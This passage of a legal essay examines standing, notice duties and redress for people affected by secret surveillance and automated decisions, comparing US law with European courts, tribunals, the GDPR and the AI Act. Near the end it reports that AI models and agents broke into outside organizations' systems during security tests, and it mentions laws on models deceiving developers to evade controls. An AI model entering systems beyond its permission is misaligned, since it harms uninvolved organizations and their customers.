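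Chemerinsky worries that *TransUnion* could even endanger suits under the Freedom of Information Act, because nobody had a traditional right to government documents. That seems unlikely, because the majority distinguished *Akins* as a case about information that the law makes available to the whole public, and the Freedom of Information Act also makes information available to the public. Under this distinction, though, a duty to tell the public about a system may, oddly, be easier to enforce than a duty to tell a person that the system rejected her.

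A person can also discover a hidden policy and still have no right to the information she wants. In 2019 the Department of Agriculture told its inspectors to stop making full annual visits to many animal-research laboratories. An internal email about the change read, "There will be no stakeholder announcement." Two animal-welfare groups found out through a records lawsuit. They argued that narrower inspections produced less complete reports, which the law requires the department to publish. The Fourth Circuit ruled against them because the law does not set a standard for how thorough the reports must be. An operator that must disclose its records could similarly avoid a notice duty by recording less.

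Notice laws can also make it harder for the people they miss to show that they were flagged. Suppose the transit agency must write to every flagged rider and does so 90 percent of the time. Then 500 flagged riders get no letter, and neither do the 995,000 whom the system cleared. For a rider without a letter, the chance of having been flagged drops from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 2,000. Her claim that she was flagged becomes less believable as the agency's compliance improves. The justices reasoned in much this way when they assumed that prosecutors were notifying defendants.

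### State and city laws on automated decisions

Federal agencies briefly had a general duty of this kind. A 2024 White House memorandum required them to give notice when they used AI in certain decisions and to let people opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept the agencies' public inventories of AI systems, as Gaikwad and colleagues note. States and cities have gone further. Two of the four laws below had not taken effect in early December 2026.

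| Law | In force | When the person hears | What she learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Since July 2023 | At least 10 business days before an employer uses the tool | That the employer will use it, and what it assesses |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Since January 1, 2026 | The act leaves the timing to state rules | That the employer uses AI in hiring, promotion, discipline or similar decisions |
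| California's automated-decision rules | From January 1, 2027 | When the business collects her data, or earlier | How the system works and how to opt out or ask about a decision |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | From January 1, 2027 | Before use, and within 30 days of a bad outcome | That the business uses the system, then what role it played |

Colorado's law is the most useful to a plaintiff. It covers jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and essential government services, with exceptions for some insurers and health-care providers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lets a business give the notice required before use through a sign or a link. After refusing someone, the business must describe the system's role and explain how to get the system's name, version, developer and data sources. The person can correct false data, but not the score,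 and can ask a human to reconsider "to the extent commercially reasonable."

A rejected tenant in Colorado should therefore be told that an automated system was involved in the decision, which Derek Mobley had to infer from the timing of his emails. Only the attorney general can enforce this duty, so she cannot sue over a missing notice. But she can use a notice she receives as evidence in a discrimination suit.

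The duty to notify depends on the business's own judgment about whether the software "materially influenced" the decision. A landlord who decides it did not will send no notice, and the tenant cannot check that judgment. The business may also withhold trade secrets, as long as it says it is withholding them.

California's rules give people more detail in fewer cases. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment. If a recruiter understands the software's score, considers the other evidence and has authority to overrule the software, the business owes no notice. Smaller companies are also exempt unless they handle or sell a great deal of personal data. Where the rules apply, a person can ask for the output about her and an explanation of how the system produced it.

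### Evidence on compliance

New York City's law is the only one of the four with a substantial record, and the record is poor. For a study published in January 2024, researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society checked 391 employers. They found that 18 had posted the required bias audit and 13 (about 3 percent) had posted a notice to applicants. Some of the others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. An applicant who sees no notice can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

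The state auditors who called the city's enforcement ineffective reviewed the same 32 companies as the responsible agency. They found at least 17 possible violations, where the agency had found one problem.

Colorado may have similar trouble. Its legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time. The state must normally give a business 60 days to fix a violation before suing. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, quotes the office's statement that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations." The Chamber wanted at least another year to comply. A lawsuit by xAI could also delay the law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by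 Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May.

None of these laws targets police surveillance. Colorado legislators considered three bills in 2026 to restrict police access to identifying data, including one on historical license-plate records, but postponed all three indefinitely, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The costs of telling people

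The most serious objection is that notice warns suspects. A trafficker who learns that police are tracking his car will change cars. Delaying notice answers most of this objection. Under the federal Wiretap Act of 1968, the people named in a wiretap order must normally get notice within 90 days after the wiretap ends, and a judge can postpone it for good cause. Delay works less well for intelligence surveillance, which may continue for years and depend on methods that the government will use again.

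People also ignore notices. The *TransUnion* majority found no evidence that anyone but Sergio Ramirez had opened the company's letters, and a job applicant who must click through a notice before applying has little reason to read it. People are more likely to read a notice that arrives after a refusal, because they already want to know what went wrong. Colorado's second notice is therefore better timed than New York's.

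A general notice can even weaken the legal claims of people who see it. A company may argue that customers who kept using its service after reading the notice agreed to be scanned, and a city may argue that transit riders who passed a posted sign could not have expected privacy. Legislators who allow notice by public posting should specify that it does not count as consent.

Businesses also worry that applicants will use an explanation to cheat. The risk depends on what the explanation reveals. A job applicant who learns that a résumé program rewards certain words can add them without becoming any better at the job. But if a borrower learns that a lender rejected her because of an unpaid debt, she can pay it, which is what the lender wants, or prove that the debt isn't hers. Colorado exempts software for preventing fraud, where the danger of cheating is greatest, but an honest customer whom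 the software wrongly flags may get no explanation.

A delayed letter would be a reasonable compromise for the transit agency. It could write to each flagged rider 90 days after the flag unless a judge agreed that the letter would damage a particular investigation. Five thousand letters would cost little, and police probably never had a reason to stop most of the recipients. The city council would also have to require the agency to log its flags and give riders a right to sue in state court if the letter did not come. Otherwise, a rider who heard nothing would be no better off than before.

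## How European law handles the same problem

Some European courts, which are not bound by Article III, let a person challenge secret surveillance without showing that officials ever used it on her.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against the 46 countries bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and correspondence. Complainants must be "victims" of a violation, which is the court's version of standing. Normally the measure must have affected them directly, and the court won't review a law just because someone objects to it. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, is a separate court that interprets EU law.

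### From Klass to Zakharov

In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers, including a judge and a prosecutor, challenged a law that let officials secretly open mail and tap phones. None of them could say that officials had done this to him. The European Court of Human Rights let them proceed anyway, for two reasons it later quoted in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). First, if secrecy made surveillance impossible to challenge, a state could remove a right simply by keeping people unaware that it had violated it. Second, the law affected everyone who used the post or the telephone, because the "menace of surveillance" itself restricts free communication. American courts have rejected both arguments, the first in *Clapper* and the second in *Laird*. The five lawyers still lost, because the European court found the German safeguards adequate.

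Later decisions were inconsistent. Some required a reasonable likelihood that the security services had collected information on the applicant, while others accepted the mere existence of the law as enough. *Kennedy v. United Kingdom* (2010) took a middle position. Malcolm Kennedy, who had been to prison after a disputed conviction for killing a cellmate, suspected that the authorities were interfering with calls to his removals business. The court said it would consider both the risk to the applicant and whether he could complain to a domestic body. If he could not, it would examine the law even when the risk was low. Kennedy could complain to a domestic body, and he lost on the merits.

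Roman Zakharov, who ran a publishing company and the St. Petersburg branch of a group that monitored press freedom, challenged Russia's requirement that phone companies install equipment giving the security services direct access to calls. In his case, the European Court of Human Rights turned *Kennedy* into a two-part test. The court first asks whether the law could affect the applicant, either because it targets a group she belongs to or because it covers every user of a service. It then asks whether her country offers an effective remedy to people who suspect surveillance. If it doesn't, she doesn't have to show any risk that officials watched her, but if it does, she must show that her personal situation puts her "potentially at risk."

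Russia had no effective remedy, so Zakharov had standing because he used a phone. He could then rely on evidence about the surveillance system instead of evidence about himself. He won after producing statistics showing that Russian judges approved 416,045 of 420,242 requests under one surveillance law in 2013, and a note in which one regional court said it never refused a request.

People in countries with worse remedies find it easier to complain in Strasbourg because the rule is meant to ensure that somebody reviews secret surveillance. The rule also gives governments a reason to set up a remedy of their own.

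### The Clapper plaintiffs under the Strasbourg test

*Pietrzak v. Poland* (2024) involved people much like the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. The five applicants were the head of the Warsaw Bar and four people who worked for or advised campaign groups. They thought their work made surveillance likely. In 2017 they wrote to the Prime Minister and the heads of the police and intelligence services, who replied that their methods were confidential.

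One of the laws the applicants challenged, on terrorism, targeted only foreign suspects. But officials could also monitor anyone who had been in contact with a suspect, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Right to respect for private life of applicants who complained* (2024). Section 702 reached Americans in much the same way. The court held that the applicants were victims without having to prove any personal risk, and it found three violations of Article 8.

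The *Clapper* plaintiffs would almost certainly have passed the same test, because the surveillance law could apply to them and Americans who are not prosecuted have no dependable way to discover or contest the surveillance. Even if the court had thought American remedies effective, a lawyer for a Guantánamo prisoner would plainly still have shown a potential risk of being monitored.

Their remedy would have been more modest. The Strasbourg court declares a violation, and a committee of governments then presses the country to comply. The court cannot strike down a law or order an agency to stop. The Polish applicants' case took nearly seven years. They asked for no damages, and three of them received about €2,600, €250 and €300 for legal costs.

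If the transit system operated in a European city that had announced the scanning but gave riders no way to complain, all 1,000,000 riders could count as victims, even though each had only a 1 in 200 chance of having been flagged. If the city offered an effective remedy, a claim by a rider who had not tried it would probably fail. A rider who had tried it would still need a personal reason to fear having been flagged, such as regularly traveling at three in the morning.

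### A tribunal that investigates for the complainant

The remedy that counted against Kennedy was the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which the United Kingdom set up in 2000. It hears complaints about covert surveillance by the intelligence services, the police and other public bodies. Lord Justice Singh, its president until 2025, explains in a lecture, *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (Singh, 2025), that a complaint costs nothing and that the complainant can often just say what she believes happened, without providing evidence.

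The tribunal then gathers the facts itself. Agencies must give it the documents it requires, and it can send inspectors to check. When one police force said it held nothing relevant, inspectors visited its offices, interviewed staff and searched its records. If the tribunal sits in secret, it can appoint a lawyer to cross-examine the agency's witnesses and argue for disclosing more to the complainant. This procedure avoids the circle because the complainant does not have to prove exposure before someone looks in the files.

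Few complainants win before the tribunal. Singh says it dismisses the vast majority of cases as frivolous or vexatious. By the end of 2009, it had ruled for a complainant only four times. In 2021, according to doc.surf's *Investigatory Powers Tribunal*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, it found 70 percent of cases frivolous or vexatious and did not rule for any complainant.

Another 13 percent of the 2021 cases ended in "no determination." The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Possible complaint outcomes* explains that this can mean either that no agency did anything to the complainant or that an agency did so lawfully. But a complainant who wins receives the tribunal's findings.

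Amnesty International was one of the successful claimants. In 2015 the tribunal found that the British signals-intelligence agency had kept intercepted emails from Amnesty's London organization for longer than the agency's rules allowed. Two years earlier, in *Clapper*, the US Supreme Court had called the American branch's fear of interception speculative.

### An American court for Europeans

The United States has since created the Data Protection Review Court, which hears complaints about US intelligence agencies without requiring proof of surveillance, but Americans can't use it. The EU's Court of Justice had twice struck down agreements that let companies send personal data to the United States, in cases brought by the Austrian activist Max Schrems. President Biden ordered the review court's creation in October 2022 to save a third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework.

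A European who suspects surveillance can complain to her national privacy regulator, which forwards the complaint to an official in the office of the Director of National Intelligence. She doesn't have to show that an agency collected her data. After the official investigates, she can ask the review court to check the result. Three judges examine the classified record, and a special advocate represents her interests. The advocate is not her lawyer and cannot tell her what is in the record.

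At both stages, the complainant gets the same standard reply, which says that the review either found no violation or led to an order to fix one. Because the reply doesn't reveal which happened, outsiders can't calculate a success rate. The European Commission reported in October 2024 that American officials had not yet received any complaints.

The body is part of the Justice Department, not the federal judiciary, so Article III doesn't apply to it. As a result, a Frenchwoman can have American judges check whether the National Security Agency lawfully collected her emails to a friend in Ohio. To sue over the same emails in federal court, the friend would have to establish standing under *Clapper*.

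The EU courts in Luxembourg must now decide whether the review court is independent enough. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision approving the Data Privacy Framework. He also sits on the board of France's privacy regulator, but Allioui (2025) notes in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* that Latombe sued in a personal capacity. The General Court ruled against him on September 3, 2025, judging the framework by the facts of July 2023, when the Commission approved it.

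Latombe appealed on October 31, 2025. He argues that the rules on appointing and dismissing the judges leave them too exposed to the government, and that the review court is not a tribunal established by law, according to *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). He also objects that American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior independent approval, and that the President can secretly change the permitted purposes. The appeal was still pending in late November 2026.

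A recent American decision may help him politically, if not legally. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), a statement by Schrems's organization, argues that *Trump v. Slaughter* undermines the framework because it lets the President control the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' privacy promises. American and European officials said in November that the ruling was no threat, as Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. Still, the review court's judges have even less protection than the commissioners had, because theirs comes from an executive order and a regulation, both of which a President can revoke.

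Latombe also had a standing problem. Under the 1963 *Plaumann* ruling, a private person who wants the EU's courts to annul a decision addressed to someone else must usually show that it affects her in a way that sets her apart from everyone else, but a data agreement affects millions of people in the same way. The *Plaumann* test is stricter than American law, under which a harm can count even if many people share it. The General Court avoided the problem by going straight to the merits. Schrems avoided it by complaining to the Irish privacy regulator, which led to an Irish court referring the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

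### Whether a reply that reveals nothing is redress

Critics of these two bodies can fairly ask what a complainant gains from a letter that doesn't tell her whether anyone watched her. The answer depends on which body sent the letter.

Suppose a British-style tribunal checked all 1,000,000 transit riders and found 1,000 of the 5,000 flags unlawful. It would tell those 1,000 riders, who could then get their flags erased and perhaps receive compensation. The other 999,000 would each receive "no determination." A rider who got that answer would still know almost nothing about whether she had been flagged, because the chance would fall only from 0.5 percent to 0.4 percent. But if she trusted the tribunal, she would know that nobody had flagged her unlawfully.

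This arrangement also addresses the US Supreme Court's worry that a ruling on standing would tell a terrorist whether he was a target. The British tribunal decides at the same time whether there was surveillance and whether it was lawful, and it discloses the surveillance only if it was unlawful, so a terrorist under lawful surveillance gets the same letter as someone who was never watched.

The American review court reveals less, which makes it closer to an internal audit than to a lawsuit. It may order an agency to delete a Frenchwoman's emails, which is a real benefit, but she will never know that it did, so she can't seek compensation or tell a journalist. Outsiders can't judge whether the court ever rules against the agencies.

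A secret hearing also produces no public ruling on what the law allows. The British tribunal partly solves this by ruling in open court on assumed facts. It decides whether a certain kind of surveillance would be lawful if it had happened, without saying whether it did. Federal judges in the United States could not do this, because Article III stops them from answering hypothetical questions.

EU law sets minimum protections for people whose data the police hold. In a 2023 case from Belgium, a man asked a watchdog to check what the police held on him, and the watchdog replied only that it had carried out the necessary checks. The Court of Justice held that he could challenge even that reply in court, where a judge could see the reasons behind it.

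### Asking what a company knows

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can ask an organization whether it holds data about them and get a copy, a right that Americans mostly lack. They don't have to show an injury or give a reason, and the organization normally has a month to answer. A person can learn this way that an organization scored them or made an automated decision about them, which an American plaintiff would need discovery to find out.

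The regulation also restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved." Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, doubted that these rules gave people much protection. They noted that few important decisions are made without human involvement, and that the law might require only a general description of the system. Two rulings have since strengthened these protections.

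After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but claimed that the rest was a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023) the Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, only the lender would have had to explain the score, and the lender did not know how it worked. CoreLogic defeated Carmen Arroyo's discrimination claim with an argument much like SCHUFA's argument that the lender had made the decision.

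In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how the system had used her data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that an acceptable explanation could tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who decides how much she may see.

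Such an explanation does much to prove traceability, but Edwards and Veale's other objections still apply. An employer can escape the rules on automated decisions if a person makes a real decision using the score. Bias may also become visible only when someone compares many people, so a single explanation would not reveal it. And few people make access requests, because pursuing one takes time and persistence. Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy," in which a right that hardly anyone can use gives the impression that the law has solved the problem.

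### Compensation for a hidden inference

European law is also more generous about what counts as harm. The Austrian postal service used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies and sold address data for targeted advertising. One man learned that the postal service had linked him to a party he disliked. It had not passed that guess to anyone else, so under *TransUnion* he would have had no standing to seek damages. Fowler's *No Harm, No Court* reports that he said he felt greatly upset and exposed, and had lost confidence.

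In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a GDPR breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that distress can count as damage and need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. It left national courts to set the amount.

British courts have taken a similar approach. In *Farley v. Paymaster* (2025), a company had mailed pension statements to the wrong addresses. A lower court dismissed most of the claims because few claimants could show that anyone had opened the envelope. The Court of Appeal revived them, holding that people can be compensated for fear of misuse if it is "objectively well-founded," but not if it is purely hypothetical. This test still depends on probability, and Fowler concedes that someone like Ashley Popa, who sued over recordings of her visit to a pet-supply website, might lose in Europe too.

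### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act fills part of the gap left by the GDPR. If an organization bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision significantly harms a person's health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the outcome. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. Unlike the GDPR's rules, the right to an explanation covers cases in which a recruiter or official made the final decision.

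The right to an explanation was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for these systems to December 2, 2027. The right is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so a rejected applicant could argue that it already applies. But it depends on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, and a company would reply that no system meets a definition not yet in force. The delay also covers the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, and a person who doesn't know that is unlikely to ask for an explanation.

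### Groups that need no named victim

Dutch welfare officials used a system called SyRI to combine government records and flag people who might be committing fraud. They used it mainly in poor neighborhoods and did not tell people when it flagged them. Several campaign groups and two citizens sued. *Legal Standing in Algorithmic Harm Cases* (Iwan-Sojka, 2025) describes how a court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that the two citizens could not sue because they had no concrete sign that SyRI had processed their data. The court required this evidence even though SyRI's secrecy made it hard to get and the Netherlands was bound by *Zakharov*.

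The groups succeeded because Dutch law lets an association sue to protect other people's interests if its constitution covers them, so they did not need a flagged member. The court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8. Iwan-Sojka points out that the case removed the system but gave nothing to the people the system had harmed.

EU law supports such suits. In 2022 the Court of Justice let a German consumer group sue Facebook over privacy violations without naming a user or having a request from one. A 2020 directive on representative actions requires every member state to let approved groups seek injunctions and compensation for consumers. A group that wants only an injunction doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money. That rule would help the transit riders' association, which almost certainly has a flagged member it can't identify, but the directive applies to businesses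 and might not cover a city's policing.

In *Feryn* (2008), the Court of Justice considered the case of a Belgian company whose director had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants. An equality body could sue even though no rejected applicant had come forward. The reasoning would have helped Neuhtah Opiotennione, who complained that she never saw the apartment ads.

Groups can also win the right to be heard and get an answer they dislike. Belgian courts have annulled two laws that made phone and internet companies store records of their customers' communications. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) describes Advocate General Szpunar's non-binding advice to the court on a third. Szpunar thinks several parts of the law go too far, but would let governments require such storage for everybody if companies kept the different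 kinds of data strictly apart. In *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention* (2026), Berthélémy and Lund, who campaign against the law, see this as an opening for a new EU-wide storage requirement.

### Shifting the burden of proof

Most European courts have nothing like American discovery, so a claimant who has standing may still be unable to prove her case. The new Product Liability Directive changes that for some AI systems. It counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

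A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

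Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a patient injured because an insulin pump's software chose the wrong dose no longer has to prove what went wrong inside the pump if the maker won't produce its records. But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover discrimination or privacy violations, so a tenant unfairly rejected by software can't use it.

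The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped her more. Under the European Commission's 2022 draft, a person who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed her had to ask the company for disclosure first, but could then ask a court to order it before she sued. If the company was at fault, the court could often presume that the fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

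Job applicants can fall back on an older, weaker rule. Galina Meister, a Russian-born software engineer, applied twice for the same job in Germany and never got an interview. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that she had no right to know who had been hired, but that a national court could treat the employer's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination. A court could treat an employer's refusal to say how its software ranked an applicant the same way.

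### Whether the courts were flooded

The British tribunal is a good test of the fear that looser standing would swamp the courts, because people can complain to it without evidence or money. Singh says it received fewer than 100 complaints in 2001, about 250 in 2015 and over 400 in 2023, and expected about 450 in 2025. That is six or seven complaints per million people in a country of roughly 69 million. The number passed 800 in 2024, but about half of those arose from the Manchester Arena bombing. The tribunal has no backlog.

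Part of the explanation is that people had not heard of the tribunal. *Powers and Safeguards*, a chapter of a British review of surveillance laws, describes it as little known for some years after it opened. Complaints surged when a campaign made it better known. After the tribunal found in 2015 that Britain's intelligence-sharing with the United States had been unlawful, Privacy International published a form that anyone could send in, and 663 people did.

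The tribunal took ten of these applications as test cases. It told applicants in Britain to explain why their own situation put them at risk, and turned away those living abroad. Two of those living abroad went to the European Court of Human Rights, which held in 2023 that Britain owes them the same duties as people in Britain when it intercepts their messages on British soil. The applications amounted to more than two years' usual work, and the tribunal handled them by asking for a little more information, which is much less drastic than requiring proof of interception.

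Privacy regulators receive far more complaints. Britain's received 42,315 in the year to March 2025, up from 39,721, according to SCL's *ICO Annual Report 2024-25*. It finished only 43 full investigations under the GDPR that year, or about one for every thousand complaints. When complaining is easy, officials may look at each case only briefly. Regulators can refuse excessive requests, but a January 2025 ruling held that a large number alone does not make requests excessive and that the person's intentions also matter, according to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*.

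These figures are strong evidence that people do not rush to complain about secret surveillance just because they can, but weaker evidence about American lawsuits. British complainants rarely win much money, and their lawyers can't recover costs from the other side in the tribunal. The prospect of $1,000 per person in an American class action would attract far more cases. The risk of too many lawsuits therefore depends at least as much on the money available as on the rules of standing. In Strasbourg, one judgment on a surveillance law also settles the question for everyone the law covers, which is a further safeguard against repeated cases.

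### Claimants who still fail

The European Court of Human Rights expects people to try their own country's remedies first, and sometimes another country's. French police broke into an encrypted phone network and shared the data with Britain. Two people arrested there as a result complained to the court about France. The court's *Terrorism Surveillance measures* (2025) explains that they counted as victims without having to admit using the network, since that might have incriminated them. They lost in 2024 because they had not used a remedy available in the French courts, even though they lived outside France.

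The largest exception is for security. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, and police can refuse an access request to protect an investigation. Europeans can therefore usually find out if a shop's software has flagged them, but if the police have flagged them, they may have to rely on a regulator to check the file on their behalf.

If the European transit system were entirely secret, the riders could not use *Zakharov*, because they would have no law or known practice to challenge. But any rider could still ask the agency what data it held about her. If the agency answered honestly, one rider who suspected something could uncover the whole system. If it claimed a police exemption, she could ask the regulator to investigate, and then ask a court to review the regulator's answer.

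## What this means for advanced AI systems

A European who asks an agency for her data can learn about a score only if the agency kept one. Officials now also use general-purpose models, which can search, summarize and compare almost any records on request. These requests may not leave a score. Some of these models work as AI agents, taking many steps toward a goal without a person approving each step. An AI agent can also harm people who have no dealings with its developer and don't know it was involved.

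### Searches that leave no score

According to Caputo, federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in an inventory updated in April 2026 and classed 445 of them (about 12 percent) as high-impact. Under the April 2025 White House memorandum, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. An official who reads a model's summary along with other papers can often say that the summary was not a principal basis for the decision. For example, the Department of Homeland Security's inventory lists a Palantir tool that uses language models to summarize tips sent to Immigration and Customs Enforcement. A summary that makes a tip sound urgent may lead officers to visit someone sooner, but the officers still make the decision.

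Gaikwad and colleagues note that the memorandum dropped the duty to give notice but kept human oversight and appeals. A person can therefore appeal a decision without knowing that she should be disputing a model's summary.

Suppose a caseworker asks a model to summarize a 300-page disability file, the summary leaves out a doctor's letter, and the caseworker refuses benefits. The applicant has lost money and can trace the loss to the agency, which is responsible for both its employee and its software, so she doesn't have to show which of them made the mistake. But she may never find out why the letter had no effect, especially if nobody saved the summary. To get a court order changing how the agency uses the model, she would also have to show that the agency will probably use it on her again.

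Suing a supplier would be harder. An agent that takes 20 steps, with an independent 99 percent chance of getting each one right, has an 18 percent chance of making at least one mistake. If one company supplies the model, another the search tool and a third the data, the applicant has to show whose product caused the mistake.

Models can also give different answers to the same question, which makes it harder to test what caused a decision. Suppose experts rerun a model that picks which tips officers investigate first. It picks the tip about one woman in 30 of 100 runs with her real name, and in 20 of 100 with a different name. If her real name never makes the model less likely to pick the tip, it made the difference in about a third of the runs that picked it. That share is too low to prove that her name probably caused the investigation. But under the equal-chance rule from the contractors'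 case, she could argue that the higher risk is itself an injury and ask for an order against the practice.

Many more people will have their records searched without any visible result. They could argue that a machine's reading of their files is an injury. The Second Circuit accepted this argument for phone records, but *Phillips* makes it difficult when the government already holds the files.

In the transit example, the agency might give officers a model that answers questions about its camera footage instead of a system that flags people. If officers asked 20 questions a day and each answer named 100 riders, the model would produce 730,000 names a year. If those names were spread evenly over the million riders, each rider would have about a 52 percent chance of appearing at least once that year, compared with a 1 in 200 chance of having a flag. The same people would probably come up repeatedly,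 so most riders' chances would be lower. Still, a rider could more plausibly allege that the system had picked her out, though appearing once in a search result is a weaker injury than having a permanent flag.

Few suits against the government over AI reach a federal opinion. Leaving aside disputes about AI in court proceedings, Yu and Hutson found that government bodies were about 7 percent of defendants in the federal opinions they studied, while corporations were 77 percent.

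### Contract limits on surveillance

A company that sells a model to the government can restrict by contract how the government uses it. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. It labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued in March.

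Anthropic could easily show an injury, because the label threatened its business. The people the contract terms would have protected had no comparable claim. Even if the department had accepted the terms and then broken them, an American under surveillance probably could not have enforced them. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court held that clinics could not sue to enforce drug-pricing agreements between manufacturers and the government, even though the clinics benefited from them. Anthropic could have enforced its own contract, but only if it had found out about the breach, and a supplier may see little of what an agency does on a classified network.

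### Victims who hear from the developer

During security tests in 2026, AI models entered the computer systems of organizations that had not agreed to take part. Anthropic described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed an incident of its own, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed intrusions into three companies.

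The developer has to discover an intrusion before it can tell anyone. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four nonprofits, alleges that OpenAI took days to discover that in July its agents had broken into the platform of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged the incident and that Hugging Face published its own findings. Many victims could not investigate an intrusion as well as a technology company can. The complaint's other examples include a university's digital library and an Australian health database.

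An organization that knows about an intrusion should have little trouble establishing standing, because breaking into a computer resembles trespass. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, generally lets a business sue only if it lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating and repairing the damage counts toward that amount. A business that doesn't know about the intrusion spends nothing investigating it, so it may have no qualifying loss until somebody tells it. The business would also have to prove that the access was intentional, and the developer would say it never meant its model to leave the test.

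The organization's customers would have a weaker case. If a model read their records and the developer then deleted its copy, the customers would be in much the same position as Trinity Bias and Robert Shaw, whose stolen license numbers had not appeared on the dark web.

No general law requires a developer to tell an organization that the developer's model broke into its systems. Every state requires businesses to notify people when someone steals certain kinds of personal data, but the duty falls on the business that held the data, not on the intruder. A business that doesn't know it was hacked can't warn its customers.

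### What frontier-model laws require

California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, often called frontier models. Their heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| What developers publish | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Their safety protocols |
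| When they report incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours of determining that one occurred |
| Who receives the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the urgent cases | A state office |
| Who can enforce the law | The attorney general, for up to $1 million per violation | The attorney general, for up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

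SB 53 probably did not require reports on most of the intrusions. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a loss of control or a theft of the model that kills or injures somebody. The only other incidents it covers are those in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Anthropic said it had found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. The law may therefore not require a report on a break-in that exposes a library's records but hurts nobody.

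Even when a developer must report an incident to the state, the victim may not find out. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymized summaries. The state can use the reports to spot a pattern across companies, but a hacked organization can't use them to start a lawsuit. SB 53 gives a right to sue only to employees whom a developer punishes for reporting dangers, and they are also the people most likely to know what happened.

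Victims would benefit more from a requirement that developers notify the owner of any outside system a model enters without permission. The developer could delay the notice while the system remained vulnerable to other attackers, but should be able to contact the owner privately at once.

### A suit to stop five developers

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court, asking the court to stop the development of more capable AI. The plaintiffs are the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

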